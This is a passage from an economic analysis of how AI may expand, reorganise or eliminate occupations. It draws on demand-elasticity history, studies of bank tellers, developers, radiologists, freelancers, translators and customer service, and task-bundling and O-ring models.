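Bessen's main evidence comes from three American manufacturing industries in which employment rose for decades alongside rapid productivity growth and then fell, a pattern economists call an inverted U. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles increased nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth increased a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven textiles and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel.

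Bessen explains this by how people value different uses of a product. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner, but curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. As the price falls, people buy the product for less valuable uses, until few new uses are left.

A small example shows how this changes the elasticity. Suppose a town has 100 possible uses for a bolt of cloth, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than its price. At $80 they buy 20 bolts. A 10% cut to $72 raises sales to 28, an increase of 40%, so the elasticity is 4. At $20, with the same tastes, they already buy 80 bolts, and a 10% cut to $18 adds only two, for an elasticity of 0.25. If labour is the only cost and each price cut comes from using 10% less labour per bolt, employment rises by 26% at the high price and falls by about 8% at the low one.

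Bessen fitted a curve based on this idea to the long-run data for each industry and obtained these elasticities:

| Industry | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen argues that falling prices explain such patterns better than rising incomes do. The older explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their budgets on necessities as they get richer, but this doesn't explain why demand for cloth, a necessity, grew so fast in the nineteenth century. Prices also changed far more than incomes. From 1810 to 2011, US output per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight-hundredfold and the inflation-adjusted price fell roughly a thousandfold. The timing also fits, since consumption took off after particular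 inventions: the power loom in 1814 for cloth, the Bessemer process in 1856 for steel and Ford's assembly line in 1913 for cars.

The elasticities are less reliable than the employment figures. Bessen calls them "very rough", and the estimates for the start and end of each period depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The curves fit the data closely, as smooth curves often do when a series moves in one direction for a century. The model also leaves out substitutes and new products. Imports account for some of the late job losses, in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

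The history of textiles is a good reason to treat "expanded" as a temporary label. An occupation can start losing jobs once the price has fallen far enough, even if what AI does for it hasn't changed. Bessen expected elasticities to change slowly and limited the argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets might be saturated after that. The textile boom lasted more than a century, but if AI lowers prices much faster than the power loom did, a market could go through the same stages in far less time.

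### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines are a well-known modern example of automation that did not reduce employment. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to econlife (2015), which drew on an article by Bessen. With cash machines, each branch needed fewer tellers and was cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches.

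*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) reports that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller, and that the average number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13. It quotes the economist David Autor, who found that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%.

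The fall in tellers per branch and the growth in branches roughly cancel out. If tellers per branch fall by a third, branches have to increase by 50% to keep the total number of tellers constant. The small national increase probably also reflects differences in the dates covered and the inclusion of branches outside cities. Teller employment rose only 5% over 17 years, and tellers became a smaller share of total employment. The example is better evidence that demand can offset automation than that demand makes an occupation boom.

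The bank teller case is also not a pure example of a price effect. Autor notes that deregulation, which allowed banks to open more branches, encouraged the expansion too. Banks did not have to lower their charges for the mechanism to work. As Oks says, they could pass the saving on as lower fees or keep it as profit, and customers gained convenience when a branch opened nearby. Tellers also began to spend less time handling cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

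The growth didn't last. The number of full-time tellers fell from 342,000 in 2007 to 163,000 in 2023, then rose to 183,000 in 2025, according to *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. There were 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, including part-time ones, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 13% fewer by 2035.

Oks attributes the decline to the smartphone. Cash machines took over some of a teller's tasks, but mobile banking removed most reasons to visit a branch. The number of bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since its peak in 2009. This evidence is mainly about timing, though Oks points out that teller employment in 2010, after the financial crisis, was close to its 2007 level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a similar explanation and adds that video kiosks and more capable cash machines will reduce the number of tellers in the remaining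 branches.

Employment in cloth-making and bank telling followed a similar path for different reasons. People still bought cloth after the 1950s, but they no longer bought much more when prices fell. Bank customers found another way to get the service. An elasticity estimated from teller employment in the 1990s would have missed both risks, because it measures how buyers respond when the existing product gets cheaper.

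### Software developers

Software development is the leading candidate for expansion by AI, and the number of developers has grown while AI coding tools have spread. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports a record 2.5 million US developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021 and earned slightly more on average, about $148,000.

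Bessen concludes that employers needed more developers because demand for software grew faster than developers' productivity. Productivity, measured as inflation-adjusted software output per developer, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year.

The comparison of output and productivity growth is weaker evidence about prices than it looks. Productivity here is output divided by the number of developers, so whenever that number rises, output must have grown faster than productivity, whether the cause was cheaper software, an investment boom or something else. The comparison therefore restates the increase in employment without explaining it. The output figure also combines the effects of lower prices, better quality and new products, all of which Bessen mentions, so it cannot show how much buyers responded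 to price alone.

The longer record gives Bessen a better argument. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025 as cloud computing, open-source code and automated testing spread, and the number of developers kept growing. Bessen writes that it is hard to see why a further 50% gain from AI would reduce that number. Such a gain would cut the labour needed per unit of output by a third, which is large but within past experience. The argument assumes that demand stays as responsive to price as before. Bessen's history of textiles shows that it may not, and Bessen acknowledges that software employment could fall if demand for new software dried up or if nobody had to design and verify it.

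Data on job advertisements are more recent but less consistent. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026. Overall postings fell by 7% over the same period. But software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while overall postings had returned to theirs.

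*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, November 2026) reports that openings for engineers at technology companies worldwide grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% over the latest year, and were below their March level. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. The two sources cover different employers and dates, so hiring may have grown outside technology companies, or the recovery may have faded after the middle of the year.

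An increase in job openings is poor evidence of expansion on its own. According to Rachitsky, engineering openings have risen by 44% since January 2024 while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to find, but employers may also be advertising posts they are in no hurry to fill. Employment can still rise while hires fall if fewer people leave their jobs.

Several features of the recovery fit a shift in demand better than a response to cheaper software. Job titles that mention AI account for 37% of the increase in Indeed's software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Many of those employers presumably want to build AI products or install AI systems, and would want to even if the price of ordinary software had not changed. Indeed's researchers say the coincidence with Claude Code "cannot be ignored", but warn that correlation is not causation and that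 many other factors affected the market. The recovery also started from a low point, far below the 2022 peak in postings.

The gains have also gone mainly to experienced workers. Senior roles, some of which also have AI-related titles, account for 71% of the increase in postings. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in employment among young developers alongside the 15% rise in listings. A single figure for the whole occupation doesn't show this divide. If AI does the work that employers used to give to beginners, the occupation can grow while getting harder to enter.

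The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in August 2026 that the number of developer jobs would grow by about 17,470 a year until 2035, according to WageDex, a site that republishes government pay and employment data. Bessen's figures imply growth of more than 120,000 a year since late 2022. The two counts may define the occupation differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the bureau expects growth to slow.

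Expanded occupations as a whole do not yet show an advantage in unemployment. Richmond found that their unemployment rate rose from 3.5% to 3.8% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the same 0.3-point increase as in at-risk occupations. Developers remain the strongest candidate for the category, because output and employment have both grown for over twenty years during large productivity gains. However, evidence is lacking that AI has lowered the price of software and that buyers have responded.

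### Radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the other common example. Imas counts over 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and describes them as augmenting radiologists by handling routine pattern recognition while the doctors concentrate on difficult cases and patients. Demand is also rising. In *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, written for a health policy institute that specialises in radiology, Gonzalez (2026) points to growing use of imaging, heavier workloads for radiologists and concerns about patients' access.

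A price effect would require AI to save radiologists a good deal of time, which is uncertain. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can in some ways slow radiology down. Someone has to check whether each finding the software flags is real. In the formula, d may be close to zero or even negative for these tools. Radiologists would then keep their jobs because the AI saves little labour, and the elasticity of demand would be irrelevant.

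The saving would also have to reach whoever decides to order a scan. Patients with insurance pay only part of the price, and doctors order scans largely on medical grounds. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a vendor's report that found reimbursement determines which imaging AI tools become widely used. If the insurer's fee stays the same, a hospital that reads scans faster keeps the whole saving.

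The radiologist's share of the price is another obstacle, because a scan also requires a machine, a technologist and a building. If the radiologist's work makes up a fifth of the price, the break-even elasticity would be 5 even with full pass-through, which is very high for a medical service.

A shortage of workers is a simpler explanation for why AI use and employment can grow together. The same vendor's report found that a lack of radiologists is leading hospitals to buy AI to increase capacity rather than replace radiologists. For example, a hospital's doctors might order 125 scans a day when its radiologists can read only 100. If AI cut the time per scan by 20%, the same radiologists could read all 125, with no job losses and no change in price.

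This protection lasts only while there is a backlog. Once radiologists can read every scan that doctors order, further time savings reduce the number of radiologists needed, unless quicker results encourage doctors to order more scans or an ageing population needs more imaging. Extra demand from an ageing population would be unrelated to AI. Because radiologists must take responsibility for their readings, OpenAI's rule would classify them as reorganised if demand failed to keep up, assuming their exposure is above the cutoff.

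### When AI competes for the extra jobs

The argument so far assumes that each additional unit of output still needs some human labour, but an employer who expands might give the new work to AI instead. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) explores this possibility with a simulated labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people.

The simulation has 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. People find vacancies slowly, as they do in the search-and-matching models that economists use to study unemployment. AI applicants see every vacancy at once and apply to five firms per period. Each firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant and adds positions when it expects the extra sales to cover the cost. It dismisses a person if an adequate AI is available and twelve periods of wage savings would exceed the cost of firing. Wages stay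 fixed. Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without it and compared the results, with AI costing 70% of the human wage:

| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment, percentage points | Fall in number of people employed | AI's share of jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 36% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 32% |

AI displaces fewer people as demand becomes more elastic, and at an elasticity of 8 the displacement is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI fills about a third of the positions in every case. When demand is very elastic, firms add enough positions for the AI systems and nearly all the people. At an elasticity of 2, firms grow from 250 positions to 312 on average, but people hold fewer positions than they would have without AI.

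With an elasticity of 1.5, people lose jobs in the simulation, whereas the first row of the earlier table shows a 12% gain. The results differ because AI in the formula makes each worker faster, so every sale still creates some work for a person. In the simulation, AI fills entire positions, and people benefit from extra demand only if they get the new jobs. An elasticity high enough to expand an occupation when AI is a tool can therefore be far too low to do so once AI can do the job alone.

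In the simulation, unemployment rose by 9.2 points when AI cost as much as a person, more than twice as much as when it cost 70% of the wage. At the higher price, firms had no reason to dismiss anyone but little reason to expand, and AI applicants still won many of the vacancies because they applied so persistently. Cheaper AI led to dismissals, but firms also created more positions. Low AI costs help for much the same reason in the formula, where they leave a larger saving to pass on to buyers.

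In Fofanah's simulation, unemployment rose by 4.1 points when firms could add or cut positions and by 23.7 points when they couldn't, so firms' ability to expand is the main limit on displacement in the model. A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a result, and which assumptions matter most, but not how many people will lose jobs in a real economy. Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised, and the model's fixed wages rule out the possibility that people keep jobs by accepting lower pay.

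The elasticities describe demand for a single firm's output, which usually responds to price far more than demand in the whole market, because a firm that cuts its price can take customers from its rivals. An elasticity of 4 or 8 may be realistic for one software company but very unrealistic for software as a whole. Fofanah also tested only elasticities above one, while Richmond's estimates for some US occupations, such as teachers and home health aides, are below one.

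## Roles at risk

An occupation is at risk if AI can do most of the work, there is no legal, relational or physical need for a person to deliver it, and extra demand is too small to make up for the labour saved. OpenAI gives data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders and some bookkeeping and administrative roles as examples. Most of these jobs involve processing, checking or passing on standardised information. Richmond puts average theoretical exposure in the US at 90% for at-risk occupations, 72% for expanded, 67% for reorganised and 27% for insulated.

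Take an invented proofreader. AI can speed up 90% of the work and nobody insists on a human reader. The time saved would cut the labour needed for existing orders by 6%, while new orders would add back 2%. The net effect is −4%, so the job is at risk. Removing one condition at a time moves it to each of the other categories:

| Condition removed | What is different | Category |
|---|---|---|
| None | | At risk |
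| AI can do most of the work | The texts are handwritten and AI can help with only 40% of the work | Insulated |
| Nothing requires a person | The law says a named proofreader must certify each medicine leaflet | Reorganised |
| Extra demand is too small | Low prices attract so many new customers that the scale effect is +7% | Expanded |

The net effect for certified proofreaders is still −4%, so at first certified proofreading loses jobs as fast as uncertified proofreading. Later, employment of uncertified proofreaders could fall to zero, whereas certification keeps a person working on every leaflet however good AI becomes.

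OpenAI's framework, like the exposure scores it starts from, treats tasks as separable. Richmond acknowledges that this simplifies how people organise tasks within occupations and may lead the framework to overstate the risk of substitution.

### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can use AI to assist a worker who still does both tasks, or have AI take over its task while a person does only the other. The second option may save more labour, but it requires the employer to separate the tasks, which means passing information between the person and the AI and correcting errors in the handoff. AI takes over its task if separation is cheap (a weak bundle) and remains an assistant if separation is expensive (a strong bundle).

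Suppose a worker paid $40 an hour handles insurance cases. Each case takes an hour, half of it paperwork and half of it talking to the claimant. AI can either halve the paperwork time at negligible cost or do all the paperwork for $2 a case. If AI does all the paperwork, the worker needs three extra minutes per case to read what it did. The table assumes that there are no other costs and that customers receive the whole saving.

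| Use of AI | Worker's time per case | Cost per case | Change in employment, elasticity 0.7 | Change in employment, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | $40 | | |
| AI assists with the paperwork | 45 minutes | $30 | −8% | +15% |
| AI takes over the paperwork | 33 minutes | $24 | −21% | +18% |

The firm splits the job if the hand-off takes less than 12 minutes. At 20 minutes, a case would cost about $35, and the firm would do better to leave both tasks with the worker.

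In the model, weak-bundle occupations lose work only once demand is inelastic enough. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes this as the point at which AI has become so productive that customers gain little from more output. In the invented example, the split job gains staff at an elasticity of 1.5 and loses a fifth of its staff at 0.7. A strong bundle gives only limited protection in this example. Every case still needs a worker who does both tasks, but the firm employs 8% fewer such workers at an elasticity of 0.7.

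Splitting a job can also reduce pay. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano described unbundling, rather than automation, as the real threat to workers. If coordination gets cheaper, AI takes more of the tasks and leaves "shells of jobs" that more people can do, so workers lose their bargaining power.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why the tasks in a job may be strongly bundled. Employers may be unable to predict which tasks a customer will need, for example when a routine call about a bug turns into a complicated account problem. One task may improve another, so a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. It may also be impossible to assign blame when AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong.

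Travel agents had a weak bundle. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved upmarket and charge for planning. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. In Garicano's view, the machine took over the weak part of the job and left the strong part. Some of the increase may reflect the lowest-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay rose.

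This history fits poorly with OpenAI's rule, which classifies European travel agents as expanded by falling prices because demand for their output is elastic. People kept travelling when booking went online, but they no longer needed an agent to book.

Accountants and bookkeeping clerks work in the same field but do different bundles of tasks. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 94% for accountants and auditors, yet the US still has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show their numbers growing while clerks' numbers fall. Garicano's explanation is that clerks record and reconcile transactions, which is easy to separate from other work, whereas accountants apply tax law to a particular client, sign audits and carry the legal risk.

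One occupation's strong bundle can also put another occupation at risk. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling can preserve the more expert job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For example, an accountant who reconciles a ledger with AI during an audit no longer needs a clerk to do it first.

Better AI can encourage employers either to split a job or to keep its tasks together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that an employer who combines a hard task and an easy one in the same job pays for the harder task's skill during both. Splitting the job avoids this waste but adds a hand-off. AI that shortens hand-offs makes splitting cheaper, while AI that shortens the tasks makes it cheaper to keep them together, because less skilled time is wasted.

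The model's main weakness in assessing particular occupations is that a bundle's strength is much easier to judge in hindsight. In the talk, Garicano acknowledged that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Without a direct measure of hand-off costs, analysts may be tempted to call a bundle strong because the occupation still exists.

### The last remaining task

Imas argues that the number of tasks in a job also matters, because an employer saves the whole wage only when no task still needs a person. Suppose a company has 200 small offices, each with one clerk who earns $50,000 a year and does five tasks. Automating a task across the company costs $4 million. After automating four tasks, the company has spent $16 million and saved no wages, because every office still needs its clerk. Automating the fifth saves $10 million a year, which recovers the $4 million spent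 on that task in less than five months.

Automating all five together would cost $20 million and pay for itself in two years. The company might therefore do nothing for a long time and then replace every clerk at once. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which every task must go well for the output to have value, and finds that firms may need to adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly.

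Workers may look more valuable shortly before their jobs are fully automated. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can raise labour income because workers have more time for the remaining tasks, which then matter more. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that employers may wait until other companies' tools can do nineteen of a job's twenty tasks, then automate the last one. These workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable. Gans is less definite about pay in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Once full automation becomes credible, workers may contribute more than ever, but their employer also has a better alternative to them.

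Firms also have a reason to delay automating tasks that workers learn from. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, workers may keep doing tasks that AI could do because the practice makes them better at the rest of the job. Automating the first few of these tasks therefore adds little to output. Automating the rest adds more, because it is then worth using the automation fully.

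Sudden displacement is less likely where workers share a pool of work. If the 200 clerks worked in one centre, automating the first task would let the company cut 40 posts and save $2 million a year, and jobs would disappear a fifth at a time. Imas's argument fits best where each site needs one whole worker, or where employers use the freed time to improve the rest of the work instead of cutting staff. Imas applies it mainly to truck driving and warehouse work, which are largely physical.

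A model of the whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) shows a similar pattern. Wages rise as automation begins and collapse as it nears completion, but they can keep rising forever if enough very complex tasks always remain. Within a single occupation, too, nobody can be sure how hard the last tasks to automate will be. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not replace software engineers, although it is further along in their profession than in any other.

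### Freelance writing

Ordering one article from a freelancer is close to hiring for a one-task job. If AI can write the article, the client saves the whole fee and has nobody to dismiss, so freelance markets should react early. The first studies suggest they did. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites Demirci and colleagues, who found that postings for automatable writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to more manual work. It also cites Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell for work AI can replace, such as writing and translation, with the sharpest declines in short-term jobs.

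*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, provides more recent data. The researchers, who include Richmond, sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work and compared the result with the jobs clients post. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, content-writing postings fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork postings overall. The table shows how that category and four others changed over the following year.

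| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2025 | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.45% | 1.84% | 1.27% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.18% | 0.51% | 0.41% |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.37% | 1.39% | 1.09% |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.52% | 1.12% | 1.23% |
| Video and animation | 1.02% | 8.60% | 9.98% |

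Content writing lost nearly a third of its share in one year. Data entry and transcription lost more than a fifth, although hardly anyone uses ChatGPT for them. Clients may be automating this work with other software. If so, some of the clearest cases of displacement won't appear in data on chatbot use.

For each of 63 categories, Chin and colleagues divided the share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by the share of Upwork postings in early 2023, and called the ratio AI intensity. The pattern in 43 categories fits substitution, with postings losing share where intensity was high or gaining share where it was low. Of the other 20, six gained share despite high intensity and 14 lost share despite low intensity.

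The early Upwork share is used to calculate both the intensity measure and the change in share, which could distort the comparison. If a category's share happened to be unusually high in early 2023, its intensity would look low and its share would probably fall afterwards. That would weaken the pattern the researchers found, so the overlap cannot explain it. Other causes could explain it, because the study is descriptive and has no comparison group unaffected by AI.

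It is also weak evidence about demand, because Chin and colleagues counted postings rather than completed articles and did not report how writers' rates changed. They found that AI-related postings offered hourly rates only about 1.5% higher than comparable postings and fixed-price budgets about 52% higher, but most of those AI-related projects were not writing.

The total amount of writing has probably risen, because people who draft their own blog posts with ChatGPT may write far more than they would have ordered from freelancers. Freelancers get none of that extra demand. Writers can therefore be at risk even if demand for text is highly elastic, for the same reason as travel agents: customers can do the work themselves.

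Freelancers who use AI to work faster may not keep the gain for long. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi platform freelancers. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. Their accounts suggest that clients who have the same tools base the price on the faster working time. If an $80 article that used to take four hours now takes one, the client may offer $20, and the writer then needs four times as many orders to earn the same amount. Thirty interviews can show that clients bargain this way, but they can't show how often it happens.

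### Translation

Translators seem to have been hurt more by losing work than by lower rates. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that their earnings on freelance platforms fell without significant changes in price. Buyers of simple translations probably switched to machine translation, which costs almost nothing, while those who still wanted a person paid about the same as before. The overall price of translation can therefore fall sharply even if human translators' rates remain stable.

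The losses also depend on the kind of text. According to *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), the market is splitting, with lower-value work under threat and good translators still needed at the premium end. Much of the remaining work in between is post-editing, in which translators correct machine output, often for poor pay. There are anecdotal reports of translators leaving the industry and claims of a talent shortage in subtitling. Either low pay or strong demand could cause such a shortage.

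The bundle model predicts arrangements like post-editing when tasks are easy to separate. The machine drafts the translation, and the translator is left with the narrower job of correcting it. But translators doubt that drafting and checking can be separated so cleanly. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports interviews with 19 professionals working across 11 languages and 11 domains. Several feared that machine translation was encroaching on necessary human judgement and verification, and that this would cause harm later. Translators have an obvious interest in the question, but they are also well placed to notice mistakes that a client who can't read the original would miss.

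Garicano was more optimistic in a Substack interview with the political scientist Mounk, saying that labour statistics show no drop in translation work. This doesn't necessarily contradict the platform studies. Freelance platforms handle many small, simple orders, which AI replaces most easily, while national statistics also include court interpreters and specialists in legal or medical texts. If both findings are right, part of the occupation is at risk and another part is being reorganised, so a single label for the whole occupation will be wrong for many of the people in it.

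### Customer service

Two randomised experiments on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace, test the two options in the bundle model. Human workers on Taobao answer customers by chat.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an AI assistant that Alibaba gave to randomly chosen workers. It diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested replies, which workers could use, change or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The workers with the lowest ratings before the experiment improved most. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

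Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier studied technical support for businesses and also found higher productivity, with larger gains for less skilled workers. They found smaller gains for skilled workers, whereas Ni and colleagues found that the quality of skilled workers' work fell.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI that takes over a task. The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 and covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For 302 of the workers, an AI system handled standardised chats while they supervised and stepped in if necessary. They handled all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled all their chats without the system.

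Chats became shorter on average, and the system had little effect on how many customers made contact again within seven days, but ratings of the chats that AI was eligible to handle fell substantially. When AI passed workers a problem it couldn't handle, they mostly preserved the quality of the service. They did worse when the system alerted them only after the customer had become frustrated, sending fewer messages and doing less to find a solution. Hand-off losses of this kind make a bundle strong, and they were smaller when workers stepped in early on their own initiative.

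The workers who supervised AI also gave more attention to their other chats, and those chats improved. Across all chats, service was faster with no material change in quality. Alibaba extended the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended.

Fewer than 10% of chats were suitable for AI, so fully automating them would have saved less than a tenth of the workers' time if they were of average length. The system dated from mid-2024, and the share of chats that AI can handle has probably grown since.

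Neither experiment measured employment or how demand responds to price. Taobao's customers don't pay for each chat, and the number of complaints presumably depends mainly on how many orders go wrong. Cheaper service may lead a company to offer longer hours or quicker replies, but it seems unlikely to double the number of refund requests. Richmond's estimate that demand for customer service is unit elastic seems high for this kind of work. One payroll study cited by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that employment fell among early-career customer service representatives.

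The most common reason to expect the occupation to survive is that customers prefer dealing with people. The lower ratings at Alibaba may partly reflect this preference, but they could also reflect worse answers. A preference for people protects jobs only if ignoring it hurts the company. Alibaba extended the system despite the lower ratings, and customers did not return with unsolved problems noticeably more often.

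Integrating AI with human work may be a more serious obstacle. Garicano describes a leading customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used a specialised AI model for two years and still needs people to recognise what customers aren't saying and prevent exchanges that would end up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from routine questions would require constant switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high."

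Alibaba reduced this cost by deciding at the start of each chat whether it was standardised enough for AI. But a routine question can become delicate halfway through. Customer service work is therefore likely to be easier to split between AI and people when it involves parcel refunds than when it involves disputes, and the number of jobs at risk depends on how well companies can tell the two apart in advance.

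Rehiring is a further reason for doubt, but there is little evidence for it. Garicano told Mounk, without giving numbers, that companies let some customer service agents go and rehire some of them for different jobs. If the new work is supervising AI or handling disputes, the rehired agents have avoided unemployment, but the companies may still need far fewer people to answer routine questions.

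## Roles reorganised

A reorganised occupation still needs people, but AI changes the mix of tasks they do. An employer may cut jobs if each person can handle far more work than before, or it may keep everyone and use their time differently.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans points out that lawyers in this position might instead have less legal work, so clients would need fewer of them. If each of a law firm's cases used to need 100 hours of a lawyer's time and now needs 10, the firm must find ten times as many cases to keep all its lawyers busy, or perhaps five times as many and spend twice as long on the human part of each. If it finds only twice as many and still spends 10 hours on each, it needs a fifth of its lawyers.

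Work can also change with little or no visible effect on headcount or pay in payroll records. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI to spend less time on documentation and routine debugging, and more time refining a tool they enjoy building.

### Legal, relational and physical reasons to keep a person

Court reporters make the official record of what people say in court. Software can transcribe speech, but most jurisdictions require a person to certify the transcript, which can take much less time than producing it. If a day in court used to require ten hours of transcription and now requires two hours of checking a machine's draft, one reporter can do the work of five, even with a person still certifying every transcript. Courts could also relax the requirement by accepting the recording as the official record or letting a clerk with less training certify the transcript.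 They have some reason for caution, because a mistake in the record can affect an appeal.

The legal protection covers only part of lawyers' work. The law generally lets only licensed lawyers represent other people in court, but a lawyer who takes responsibility for a review of 5,000 contracts does not have to read them all. Licensing also keeps out unlicensed competitors, but clients can still use a chatbot to draft a simple contract themselves, just as travellers could do without an agent once they could book online. Clients may still want a lawyer they trust, but this is usually a senior lawyer, so that trust does little to protect juniors who review documents in the background.

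A requirement for a person's continuous presence protects more jobs than a requirement for their signature. A class needs an adult in the room for every hour of the school day, so halving the time teachers spend on marking does not by itself let a school employ fewer of them. But the adult need not be a fully qualified teacher. If AI planned the lessons, explained the material and marked the work, a school under financial pressure might hire less trained supervisors instead. The children would come to know them just as well, but teaching might not survive as a profession.

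AI's effect on a teaching job also depends on the form of teaching, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. A lecturer does much of the work that suits AI, such as background research and drafting slides, in one block before the lecture. AI can do the whole block, and the lecturer only has to check the final version. A tutor switches constantly between this kind of work and finding out what the student has misunderstood, so the tutor can hand little over to AI. The paper predicts that AI will enter tutoring as a complete AI tutor once the technology is good enough. Tutoring could therefore change little at first and then face a direct substitute, protected mainly by students' wish for a human relationship.

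### The O-ring model

Even when a job still needs a person, the time AI saves can either improve the work or reduce the number of workers. Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model shows when it improves the work. It builds on a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer and takes its name from the faulty seal that caused the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Imas sets it out in these steps:

1. A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. If one task has a quality of zero, the whole output is worthless.
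2. The worker has h hours. A task that gets hₛ of them has quality a × hₛ, where a is the worker's productivity.
3. The best plan is to divide the time equally. Each task then has quality q = ah/n, and output is qⁿ.
4. The firm automates k tasks with machines of fixed quality m. The worker divides all h hours among the other n − k tasks, so output becomes mᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Dividing the new output by the old gives the condition for output to rise:

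(m/q)ᵏ × (n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 1

The first factor is the machine's quality relative to the worker's before automation. The second, the "focus effect", is the gain from the worker spending more time on the remaining tasks. The focus effect is greater than one whenever the firm automates some but not all of the tasks, so a machine can raise output even if it is worse than the worker.

Suppose a consultant divides a 40-hour week among research, data analysis, slides and client meetings, and achieves a quality of 1 in each.

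| Tasks automated | Machine quality | Hours per remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0.8 | | | 0.41 |

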